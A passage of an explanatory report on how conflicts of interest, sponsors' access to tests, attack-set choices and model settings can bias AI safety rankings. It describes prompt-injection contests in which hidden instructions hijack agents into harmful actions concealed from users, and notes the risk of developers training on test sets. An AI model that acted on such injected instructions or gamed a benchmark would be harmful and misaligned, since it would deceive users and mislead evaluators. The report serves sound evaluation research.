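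The access evaluators get in practice still falls some way short of the letter's terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot that followed in November appeared much more restrictive. Transluce agreed to six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another evaluator will place six people there for four months and obtained the right to explain the limits of its work in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential.

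### Transluce's policy as a worked disclosure

Most funding disclosures only name the donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also gives proportions. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations with no conditions on their use. It received nothing directly from AI developers, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

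If Transluce ranked a model from Anthropic against one from OpenAI, it would have more financial reason to favour Anthropic, since more than five times as much of its money came from Anthropic's side. If every donor at Anthropic stopped giving, Transluce would lose almost a third of its income. The figures don't include the number of donors, which matters because a single donor who gave the whole 32% could do far more harm by leaving than any one of 300 employees who gave it between them. The figures also don't cover 2026, when Transluce began its OpenAI pilot.

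The pilot might incline Transluce to be lenient with OpenAI in the hope of being invited back, whereas rival donors might incline it to be hard on the company. There is no reason to expect these influences to be equally strong, and they may affect different decisions, so they may not cancel out. For example, donors' interests might affect which risks Transluce studies, while the hope of further access might affect how it words a criticism.

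Transluce also refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. The organisation itself holds no equity in developers. Its staff must report potential conflicts, and anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent, may not evaluate that developer's systems. With each set of findings, Transluce discloses whether it has received money from the developer concerned, its immediate competitors or the employees of either. A result about OpenAI should therefore come with a note about donations from Anthropic's staff.

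METR is funded by donations but cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has taken no money from the companies themselves, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, once described a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from developers' employees as long as they came to less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. Barnes also explained that such money is hard to refuse because METR competes with the developers for researchers, at salaries the developers keep raising, and its fundraising limits how many it can hire.

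A useful disclosure for a ranking of Models A and B would be short and specific. It might state that Developer A's staff gave 32% of the evaluator's income last year through 40 gifts, the largest of them 5%, while Developer B's staff gave 6%. It might also state that only A supplied free tokens, that one of the six testers left B fourteen months ago, and that neither company saw the results before publication. Someone comparing the two scores would then know which decisions to examine first.

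### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that all this falls well short of independence because the Forum's twelve member organisations share too many funders and staff with the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and people move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell. After the post appeared, people involved in the Forum's work pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman replied with a list of loopholes in it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

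The sequel opens with an invented case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

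AEF-1's question about employment uses the word "simultaneously", so it misses someone who left a developer last month or is about to join one. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous four years. Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the Anthropic assessment, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which lists him among its technical staff, and then contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. That report's checklist does not mention his previous job. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, which credits him as a contributor to the model's system card, its published safety report.

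These examples support the criticism of the question but are weaker evidence of concealment. "No" was the correct answer to the question METR was asked, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure in the same report. Cunningham and the co-author both describe their work for OpenAI on their own websites. Transluce's policy has the same gap as AEF-1, because its automatic recusal applies only to people who currently work for a developer. An easy fix would be to ask about the past four years and any current talks.

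The rule on control mentions only the company under test, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking the rule. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* confirms that Goodfire is one of its four assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control. An investment is not control, and OpenAI chose Goodfire despite having the most to fear from a rival's influence. That should reassure people about Goodfire's findings on OpenAI, but not about a ranking in which Goodfire compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

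Definitions that stop at spouses, partners and dependents, as Transluce's does, leave out friends and other relatives, such as the sister in the invented case. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. In a ranking, such ties matter most when they are lopsided, because testers with friends at every developer have less reason to favour one than testers whose friends all work at the same place.

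A developer can deny future access to an evaluator who embarrasses it. Gyges similarly notes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A standard for evaluators can't do much about this because it doesn't bind developers. Only a contract or a law could remove this threat, which is presumably why the open letter asks the companies for protection from retaliation.

**Donors' stakes.** AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' investments in AI companies. Counting donations from developers' employees can miss these investments. Transluce's policy counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money, so the 32% would leave out a former employee who kept a fortune in shares, as well as any outside investor. METR's ban on donations also applies to employees. Gyges traces METR's funding further back and finds ten million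 dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme had received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the grant to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

The best defence of the evaluators starts with AEF-1's general rule, which requires disclosure of any relevant potential conflict, even if the checklist doesn't ask about it. METR's policy is similarly broad. Staff write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. A sister's shares or a job offer would plainly count. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which an evaluator anxious to please would have left out or played down.

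Criticizing evaluators for their conflicts of interest can also discourage them from disclosing any. Bak-Coleman and Gyges could document many of these ties only because the evaluators, or people who work for them, had made them public. An evaluator that disclosed nothing would have given them less to write about. People who use rankings should therefore hesitate to treat a long list of conflicts as worse than no list.

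Neither critic identifies a finding that these connections changed, and Bak-Coleman says the concern is with the structure and its legitimacy rather than individuals' intentions. The concern is fair because the public has to decide whether to trust an evaluator before anyone can measure its bias. The first post's map of the connections is better treated as a set of leads than a finished record, since Bak-Coleman made it with extensive help from AI and asks for corrections.

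### When the sponsor can see the test

A sponsor can also distort a comparison without affecting the evaluator's motives, if paying for the test lets the sponsor see the questions.

The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but its agreement with Epoch AI prevented the nonprofit from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch AI also said it was holding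 back the solutions to about 50 problems to check results independently.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but this was a different version of the model, probably run with less computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems. However, outsiders could not tell an honest score from one raised by preparation, and OpenAI's competitors had no such access.

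In a safety test, the same access would let a developer train its model to refuse the requests in the attack set. Suppose the set has 300 requests and Developer A, which paid for the test, has seen 250 of them. Model A gives harmful help on 20% of requests it has not been trained on, and training lowers this to 5% on the 250. Its overall rate is then (12.5 + 10) / 300, or 7.5%. Model B, whose developer saw none of the requests, gives harmful help on 16% of them. Model A ranks well ahead, although Model B is safer on requests that neither model has been trained on.

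The 50 unseen requests are the hold-out set, and they can expose the problem. Model A's rate is 15 points higher on them than on the other 250, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But 50 requests are too few to correct the ranking, because the expected result is 10 successes against Model A and 8 against Model B, a difference too small to tell the models apart. An evaluator who plans to rely on a hold-out set should make it large enough to rank the models by itself or, better, show the sponsor nothing until the test is over.

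### Comparing the remedies

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the cheapest and most common remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with advice from others who had examined it more closely. The estimators and some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, but other advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those who knew their conflict would be disclosed about $24. The estimators discounted this last group's advice more heavily, but not by enough, and their guesses were higher and less accurate than when the conflict was hidden.

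The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, and they may feel entitled to exaggerate once the other person has been warned. Discounting is no easier with a ranking. Readers who learn that 32% of an evaluator's income came from Anthropic's staff still don't know whether to add nothing, one point or five points to the attack success rate of Anthropic's model. In the experiment, though, the estimators had no way to check the advice, and the advisers had no reputation to protect. If an evaluator discloses a tie and also releases the logs, a rival developer can examine them. Disclosure is much more useful when people learn from it what to check and are able to check it.

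Recusal keeps a person with a conflict out of the decision, but it can be partial. Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations whose guideline panels let a member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee help set up OpenAI's models correctly but leave the disputed answers to others. This keeps the expertise, which is the usual argument for hiring such people. Recusal works badly in a very small team, and it can't deal with a conflict that everyone in the organisation shares, as when a third of its income comes from one developer's staff.

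A ban on equity is simple to state and fairly easy to check, and there is now little disagreement about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it among the company's criteria for independence. But the ban covers only shares people already own, not shares they might later be offered. The man in Bak-Coleman's story owned no shares when he wrote his report. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have just tested would cover that gap, and OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include both conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

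Under pooled funding, developers, governments or charities pay into a common fund, and the fund's managers choose the evaluator. In the example of the five honest evaluators, this would stop Developer A from picking the one whose methods suited it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It claims that safety assurances now rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is true of much of the work that requires special access, but it overstates the problem overall, because several current rankings come from organizations that test models without being asked.

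Pooled funding also has weaknesses. If every developer pays an equal share, an evaluator gains nothing by favouring one of them but may still go easy on all of them, so pooling does more to prevent bias in the order of a ranking than in the scores. A pool can also hide its donors. METR already takes money from pooled funds, and anyone worried about donors' stakes would want to know who contributes to them. Companies are also unlikely to set up a pool unprompted. In the large sample of head-to-head drug trials, rival companies jointly paid to compare their own products only three times. Governments are the obvious alternative, but they have national interests, for instance when they test another country's models.

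The remaining option is to use several evaluators whose interests conflict. Suppose Models A and B both have a true rate of unsafe responses of 20%. An evaluator with ties to Developer A measures 20% for Model A and 24% for Model B, and one with ties to Developer B measures the reverse. The average is 22% for each model, which correctly shows a tie. A finding that Model A is safer would be stronger evidence if it came from the evaluator with ties to Developer B than if it came from the one with ties to Developer A.

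This works only if the interests conflict. OpenAI's four assessors differ in expertise, but all four depend on OpenAI for access, so averaging their results would not remove any leniency caused by that dependence. They also have people in common. According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's board members was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. For a ranking, each developer could nominate one evaluator, and both evaluators would run the same attack set under rules agreed beforehand. This would cost roughly twice as much, but it is the only one of these remedies that uses conflicts of interest instead of trying to remove them. It would be most worthwhile for the few decisions that need judgment, such as settings and disputed answers, and a single evaluator could do the rest.

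### What governments require

There are still few binding rules, and they mostly apply to developers. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report from the European Commission's AI Office, covers who counts as qualified and independent. Because the Code's duties fall on the developer of each model, it sets no test of independence for an outsider who ranks models from several companies.

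Nine national governments and the EU have been working on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators, but it is not legally binding.

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to partner with independent external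 auditors or evaluators. Unless someone else makes the appointment, each company can still choose among the five honest evaluators.

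## Choosing the attacks

Even an evaluator with no ties to any developer can determine the order of a ranking by choosing which harms, requests and attacks to test and how long to keep trying.

### Which requests count as harmful

Evaluators can define harm by borrowing from developers' usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests drawn from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Few of the ten political requests clearly breached OpenAI's policy, largely because eight of them asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. When Llama 3 received that request, it offered to help, asked for details and seemed to assume that the campaign was for marketing. A judge that marks this response as a successful attack penalises the model for answering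 a harmless question.

The difficulty of the requests also affects a model's score. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody calibrates difficulty across kinds of harm, so a set of requests might combine a beginner's test on adult content with a graduate-level test on hate speech. The overall score then depends on how many requests of each kind the evaluator happened to include.

An attack set can also fit one developer's policy better than another's. Suppose Developer A bans political campaign material and Developer B allows it. The attack set has 80 requests that both developers ban and 20 for campaign material. Each model wrongly answers 10% of the requests that its own developer bans, and Model B also answers all 20 campaign requests, as its developer intended. Model A's attack success rate is 10% and Model B's is 28%, although both models follow their developers' rules equally well.

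This is fair if the evaluator has a good argument that campaign material is harmful and has made it part of the estimand, but not if the 20 requests are there only because someone copied Developer A's policy. The evaluator could rank the models on the 80 requests that both developers ban and report the other 20 separately. But a developer could then remove a harm from the ranking by allowing it, so the evaluator needs its own definition for serious harms.

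### Where the attacks come from

Evaluators often collect attacks that have already worked on some model, because most attempts fail and testing with failed attacks would waste money. Suppose an evaluator keeps only attacks that broke Model A, and 20% of them also work on Model B. The attack success rate is then 100% for Model A and 20% for Model B. If the evaluator had instead kept only attacks that broke Model B, and 20% of those worked on Model A, the rates would be reversed.

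| Share of attacks collected on Model A | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 0% | 20% | 100% |

If *w* is the share of attacks collected on Model A and *t* is the share that transfer to the other model, the gap between the scores is (1 − *t*)(2*w* − 1). With the assumed *t* of 20%, a 60 to 40 split produces a gap of 16 points. That assumption is realistic, since Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50% in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

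The formula doesn't include how hard the attacks were to find. If testers needed 50 attempts for each success against Model B and 5,000 for each success against Model A, a set with equal numbers of attacks found against each model would still show a tie. Balancing the sources removes the bias, but it can also remove the difference the ranking was supposed to measure. An evaluator who balances the sources should therefore also publish how many attempts each attack took to find.

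Researchers noticed the source problem in tests of reading and reasoning before it came up in safety rankings. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four existing tests and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, then repeated this with 18 models. The models' ranking on the remaining questions depended on which model was used for filtering, and a model did especially badly on questions filtered with its own base model. The models were small and the tests did not involve misuse, but the mechanism is the same.

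Attacks also go out of date. Prompts that had fooled ChatGPT in the contest behind *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) worked poorly when researchers replayed them on a later version, largely because OpenAI kept updating the model. A collection of attacks that was biased against a model might therefore become biased in its favour within months.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on transfer, from a contest that Gray Swan ran. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times.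 In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action, and in most the agent also had to hide this from the user.

Participants chose which models to attack, but the website hid the models' identities behind false names that differed for each participant. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

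The UK's AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the contest. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design, Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. All three have employees among its authors, and Google has none. Awkwardly, the company that proposed the contest also won it. But Amazon helped to design the scenarios too, and its Nova 1 Premier was one of the weakest models when the researchers replayed the attacks. The false names also made it hard for participants to favour any developer. A biased choice of scenarios probably could not explain a 17-fold difference between the best and worst models.

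The scenarios did affect the size of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when the agent operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 8.9% when it used other software tools. Without the computer scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last, since the replayed attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 51% for Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. They worked on Claude Opus 4.5 only 2.5% of the time.

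Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 of the attacks and Opus of only 44, because so few attacks on Opus had succeeded. Those 44 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks from Qwen worked on Opus, though they worked on the more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out the same one-way pattern.

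Opus was the most robust model in the contest, but a ranking based only on the 44 attacks that had worked on it would have put it behind at least one other model. When the researchers replayed those attacks, at least half worked on Opus again, while only 44% worked on one of the other models.

One-way transfer makes a balanced set more useful than the earlier table suggests. Suppose 60% of the attacks collected on Model A work on Model B, but only 5% of those collected on Model B work on Model A. With equal numbers from each, attacks succeed 52.5% of the time on Model A and 80% on Model B, so the ranking correctly puts Model A first as the safer model. With attacks from Model A alone, the success rates would be 100% and 60%, and the ranking would wrongly put Model B first.

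A model that was not in the contest has an advantage on replayed attacks, because none of them came from it. Gemini 3 Pro had this advantage, and its attack success rate was 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 attacks that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, removing them would lower its rate only to about 37%. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, most likely a real improvement in the model.

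### Developers who see the attacks first

Developers want attack data because it helps them fix their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors of an earlier Gray Swan contest, which drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the co-sponsors would receive all the attacks. Researchers then built a benchmark from the contest by sampling up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes these 4,700 attacks as a private leaderboard. The attacks were withheld from the public, but the co-sponsors had been promised the data they were sampled from.

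Early access distorts a ranking less if the rival developer has it too. On the balanced set from the first table, both models score 60%. If Developer A obtains the attacks collected on its own model and trains against them, their success rate on Model A falls from 100% to 10%. The attacks from Model B still work on Model A 20% of the time, so Model A now scores 15%, while Model B still scores 60%. If Developer B does the same, both models score 15% and the order is fair again, although both scores now make the models look safer than they are.

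Anthropic later used this benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, where the model ranked as the most robust in the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been promised the same data, and their models did much worse, so early access can't easily explain Anthropic's lead over them. Early access might explain part of a lead over a developer that was not a sponsor.

Gray Swan's terms for the newer contest are stricter. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and Gray Swan holds back the rest. Participating developers still get the attacks that fit their own models best, which are the most useful to train on. New scenarios in each round limit this advantage, because developers can't train in advance on attacks that don't exist yet.

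Developers continue to pay for contests in which their own models compete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection, the developer of Beam, is co-sponsoring a Gray Swan contest that includes the model. Rival companies share the cost, so no single sponsor controls the contest. Sponsorship could still affect the ranking if it gives developers earlier or fuller access to the attacks.

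### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is cheap to run, and anyone with access to it can repeat the test. It also treats every model alike, though only in that each faces the same words. But Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 system card that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

For the benchmark results in that system card, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. This makes the set depend less on any one source, but it leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness found in only one model. If Model A shares many small weaknesses with other models and Model B has one large weakness of its own, attacks selected this way will expose Model A's weaknesses but miss the one in Model B that a real attacker would look for.

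Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, adapts its attacks to the model's responses. In coding tasks with the models' extended thinking switched on, it broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.3% of cases on the first attempt and in 10% within 200 attempts. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17.7% and 70%.

Adaptive tests have problems too, since their results can vary a good deal from run to run. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade broke Sonnet 4.5 within 200 attempts in 85.7% of cases without added safeguards and in 92.9% with them. The safeguards probably didn't help the attacker. The percentages match 12 and 13 successes in 14 scenarios, so a single scenario could account for the difference.

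An automated attacker may also give some models an advantage. A developer that has tested its models with the evaluator's tool for a year has had time to fix the weaknesses it tends to find, while a developer new to the tool has not. The evaluator can check for this by running a second attacker that no developer has used and seeing whether the ranking changes.

For a ranking, it makes sense to run both kinds of test. The fixed set shows how the models respond to identical attacks, and the adaptive test shows how each model holds up against someone trying to break that specific model. If the two tests rank the models differently, the evaluator should publish both rankings rather than average them.

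### How many attempts

Suppose Model A has a 3% chance of giving harmful help on each attempt at any request, while Model B always gives harmful help on 5% of requests and never on the others. With one attempt per request, Model A looks safer. After *n* attempts per request, the expected share of requests on which Model A has given harmful help at least once is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, while Model B's share stays at 5%.

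| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% |

Both columns are correct, but the order reverses at the second attempt. The first row matters most if the developers block an account after one suspicious request, while the last row is more relevant if an attacker can open new accounts and automate the requests. An evaluator who has seen all four rows and publishes only one can choose which model ranks first.

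Real models behave a little like both of these. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the risk was spread across more requests. Fewer had practically no chance of success, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

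They also tested plain repetition by sending another version of Llama 2 each of the 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, undisguised and at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and both include the requests that were not really harmful. Even so, it is hard to credit a high success rate to a clever attack without knowing how many tries it had.

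In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind between two attack methods. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters the letters of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random method had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The study compared attacks, but rankings of models can reverse for the same mathematical reason.

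Testing 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues worked out how to predict the result from fewer. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given request. The expected success rate after *N* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ over all requests. They assume that *p* varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. If an evaluator has measured a rate *R* after *n* attempts, the predicted rate after a larger number *N* is

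1 − (1 − *R*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵃ.

For example, if 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.3, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. A larger *a* means that fewer requests have a near-zero chance of success, so the success rate rises faster.

In tests with 159 requests, three attack methods and two models, predictions from 100 attempts missed the true success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, missed by 12 points. Both models were small or fairly old, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from failures. It also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which would be badly wrong for a model like Model B, where 95% of requests never do. The formula is good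 for planning tests, but using it to rank models at untested attempt counts is risky.

Published results show why it is useful to measure attack success after more than one number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates for that model on the Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success on every target, the rate after 100 attempts would be about 99%. The model must have been much harder to break on some targets than on others.

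Some rankings are the same at every number of attempts tested. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate after one attempt is higher than Opus 5's within 15, so no number of attempts between 1 and 15 could reverse the order on this benchmark.

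Developers' reports rarely allow such a comparison. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on a different test that used known attacks. Google had published no such results for its Gemini 3 models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the attempt counts before the test and reporting the results for every count, along with how varied the attempts were. Near-copies of one attack are a much weaker test than the same number of different attacks.

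### How much effort goes into each model

Attackers in a public contest choose which models to attack. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the number of attempts ranged from about 14,000 on OpenAI's o3, which was added late, to about 119,000 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the later contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000.

Whether unequal numbers of attempts distort a ranking depends on how the score is calculated. Suppose Models A and B both have a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, but testers make 50 attempts per request on Model A and 10 on Model B. Model A fails at least once on 64% of requests and Model B on 18%. Dividing successful attacks by total attempts, as Gray Swan did, gives the correct rate of 2% for both.

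Dividing successes by attempts doesn't correct for differences in attackers' skill. Suppose that experts succeed on 5% of attempts and beginners on 1%, whichever model they attack. Model A gets 1,000 attempts from each group, while Model B gets 500 from experts and 1,500 from beginners. The measured rates are 3% and 2%, although the models are equally safe. This could easily happen in a contest where a few people do most of the work. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

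Dziemian and colleagues argue that their ranking reflects the models rather than the attackers. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. This suggests that the number of attackers didn't distort the ranking, but differences in their skill could still have done so. The researchers acknowledge that the next contest should spread attackers' attention more evenly across models. An evaluator with a paid team can assign models to testers at random and give each tester the same number of hours on each model.

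Evaluators also have to choose whether to attack each model with the same number of attempts, the same number of hours or the same spending. These give different results when one model is slower or more expensive than another. The evaluator should pick the unit that limits the attacker in the threat model, which might be money for an amateur and time for a criminal group.

### Rules for a fair attack set

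These rules would prevent most of the reversals described above:

1. Before testing, two reviewers write down what a harmful answer to each request would contain, and the evaluator drops any request on which they can't agree. Requests that only some of the developers ban get a separate score.
2. The evaluator collects the same number of attacks on every ranked model, or collects them all on unrelated models outside the ranking. It publishes each model's score separately for each source. If a new model joins, testers collect attacks on it too.
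3. Every model gets the same testers, the same budget and the same rule for when to stop. The evaluator reports how many attempts it took to find the attacks, since balancing the sources hides this.
4. No developer sees the attacks before the test. If one has seen some of them, the evaluator leaves those out of the ranking for all models.
5. The evaluator fixes several attempt counts in advance, such as 1, 10 and 100, and publishes the order at each.

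The fourth rule conflicts with outside checking. Because the earlier study had published all 160 of its requests, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some of the "harmful" ones were harmless. If the set had been sealed, nobody outside would have known. But publishing working attacks helps criminals and lets developers train their models on the test.

As a compromise, Gray Swan published its testing software and 95 attacks, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, which can run the benchmark themselves. It chose the 95 because they had broken Qwen but no closed model. They are therefore fairly safe to publish, but they are among the weakest attacks in the set, so they are a poor sample for checking the rest.

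A plain request for help with a crime usually reveals nothing dangerous, so the evaluator can publish a random sample of requests before the test and all of them once it retires the set. Only the attacks, the techniques for getting models to answer those requests, need to stay secret for longer. A reviewer whom none of the developers pays could inspect a random sample of the attacks and report how many were valid, which models they came from and who had seen them. The evaluator can also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed set before the test, so that nobody can swap attacks unnoticed after seeing the scores.

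## Fixing the version and settings of each model

Once the attacks are ready, the evaluator has to decide exactly which system to test, because one model name can cover several. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then, about a month after launch, tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had managed before.

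Two nearly identical systems can also have different names. Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks its cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. A cyber misuse score for one would be badly wrong for the other.

Published results seldom contain enough detail to identify the model version and settings tested. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and had to match up labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before comparing them. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. These figures cover results of all kinds, not just safety scores, and settings are only one possible reason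 for the differences.

### What to fix and record

An evaluator should fix seven things for each model before testing and write them down:

- the exact version, which means the developer's full identifier for a hosted model or a digital fingerprint of the files for a downloaded one, with the dates of the first and last requests;
- the access route, which may be the developer's chat app, its API (the interface through which other programs use the model), another company's servers or the evaluator's own machines;
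- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message;
- the reasoning effort, or how much the model works through a problem before answering, along with settings such as temperature;
- the tools the model can use, such as web search or a command line;
- the type of account, since developers may allow verified users to do more than strangers;
- the safeguards that were switched on.

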